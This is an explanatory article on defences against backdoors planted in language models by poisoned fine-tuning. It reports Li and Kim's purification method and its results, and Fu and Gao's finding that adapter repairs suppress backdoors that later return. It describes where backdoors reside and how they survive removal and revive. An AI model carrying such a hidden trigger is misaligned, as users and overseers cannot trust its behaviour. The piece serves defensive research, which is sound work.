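Li and Kim first examined which parts of a model hold a backdoor. Each block of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In a poisoned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, they removed the backdoor by undoing the changes to all the feed-forward parts, but not by undoing those to all the attention parts. The backdoor was spread so widely that it survived unless they undid the feed-forward changes in at least 12 consecutive blocks. This redundancy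 could also explain why resetting the telltale weights in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* had so little effect.

Their removal method treats the suspect model rather like a patient receiving several vaccines:

1. The defender makes six copies and plants a different, known backdoor in each.
2. The defender trains six more copies on the same data without the poison, and subtracts their weights from those of the poisoned copies. What remains is mainly the effect of the poison.
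3. The defender finds the parts of the model that changed strongly and in similar directions across the six pairs, and resets or disables them in the original model.
4. Brief fine-tuning on about 200 clean examples repairs the damage.

They tested this on five attacks. The table gives average attack success rates for two target behaviours, writing in a slanted tone and refusing requests. "Best rival" is the most effective of five other defences that also had access to the whole model. In the last column, the defender could change only an adapter.

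| Llama 2 size and target behaviour | No defence | Best rival | Li and Kim, whole model | Li and Kim, adapter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, slanted tone | 28.2% | 8.7% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 13 billion, slanted tone | 52.4% | 17.9% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| 7 billion, refusal | 82.0% | 43.6% | 6.7% | 10.8% |
| 13 billion, refusal | 87.8% | 61.8% | 26.5% | 12.9% |

The paper prints 84.8% for the undefended model in the last row, but its five results average 87.8%.

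The method beat every rival on average, often by a wide margin. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same 200 clean examples had almost no effect. The low figures for slanted tone overstate the method's success, because two of the five attacks worked in fewer than 7% of tests even without a defence. The refusal results are a better guide, and in those tests the method left a backdoor that still worked about a quarter of the time in the larger model. SecurityLab's story opened with a fall from nearly 100% to between 0% and 10%, but the other two methods produced those numbers.

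The vaccine analogy also explains less of the success than the paper suggests. In a test on the refusal backdoor, selecting parts only by how strongly they changed cut attack success to 10.3%, about the same as the full method's 10.7%. Selecting them only by whether they changed in similar directions left it at 77.0%. The full method, which combines the two criteria, preserved slightly more of the model's general ability. The number of copies mattered, since using a single pair left attack success at 40.9%.

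The purified models lost some quality. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 5.7 after the whole-model treatment, compared with 6.3 for a clean model and 3.5 for the poisoned one. It solved 17.6% of school mathematics problems, compared with 23.0% for the clean model.

These losses matter because the method doesn't detect backdoors. A cautious user would have to apply it to every suspect model, including clean ones, and do 12 extra training runs each time. The share of the model to disable also had to be set separately for each model, from 3% of the feed-forward channels to 8% in the two whole-model cases. All the models dated from 2023 and had 7 or 13 billion parameters. All the backdoors came from fine-tuning, so the method has not yet been tested on one that came from pretraining.

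### Suppressed or erased?

Another of the three methods in SecurityLab's story, also by Li and Kim, removes backdoors from adapters without retraining. It finds the directions in which a backdoor influences the model and cancels them. Later in November, Fu and Gao (2026) tested this kind of repair in *Suppression Is Not Erasure* and found that it leaves much of the backdoor in place.

An adapter changes each layer it affects by adding the product of two small matrices, B and A. Fu and Gao's simplest repair finds the direction u in which the adapter's output shifts most when a short phrase follows an instruction, then removes that direction from B:

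B′ = B − u(u<sup>T</sup>B)

This took under five seconds and cut attack success from 60.4% to zero. The defender didn't need the trigger, because harmless polite phrases gave nearly the same direction. The method worked less well on one model, Spark-X2.6-4B, whose backdoor was spread more evenly over several directions.

Fu and Gao then trained repaired models on five poisoned examples to see how quickly the backdoor came back. After one pass through the examples, attack success was between 91.7% and 100% for most of the published repairs they tested, including the October method by Li and Kim, *LoRA-Patch* and the method from *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*. Attack success for a clean model was still zero after one pass, so the repaired models had kept some of the backdoor. Fu and Gao did not test the March method for unknown backdoors.

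The practical danger is smaller than it looks from those numbers. The clean model also reached 100% after a second pass, so an attacker who can retrain a model doesn't need a leftover backdoor. Leftover backdoors are more worrying if harmless training could revive them, as it did after the pirate training in the attempt to replicate *Sleeper Agents*.

Fu and Gao also proposed a stronger repair that removes six directions and replaces them with directions from a benign adapter. Attack success stayed at or close to zero after one pass and reached about 43% after two. Like the simpler repairs from Fu and Gao and from Huo, this one assumes that the defender has a clean base model. Such a defender can always remove the backdoor completely by deleting the adapter, then train a new adapter on trusted data.
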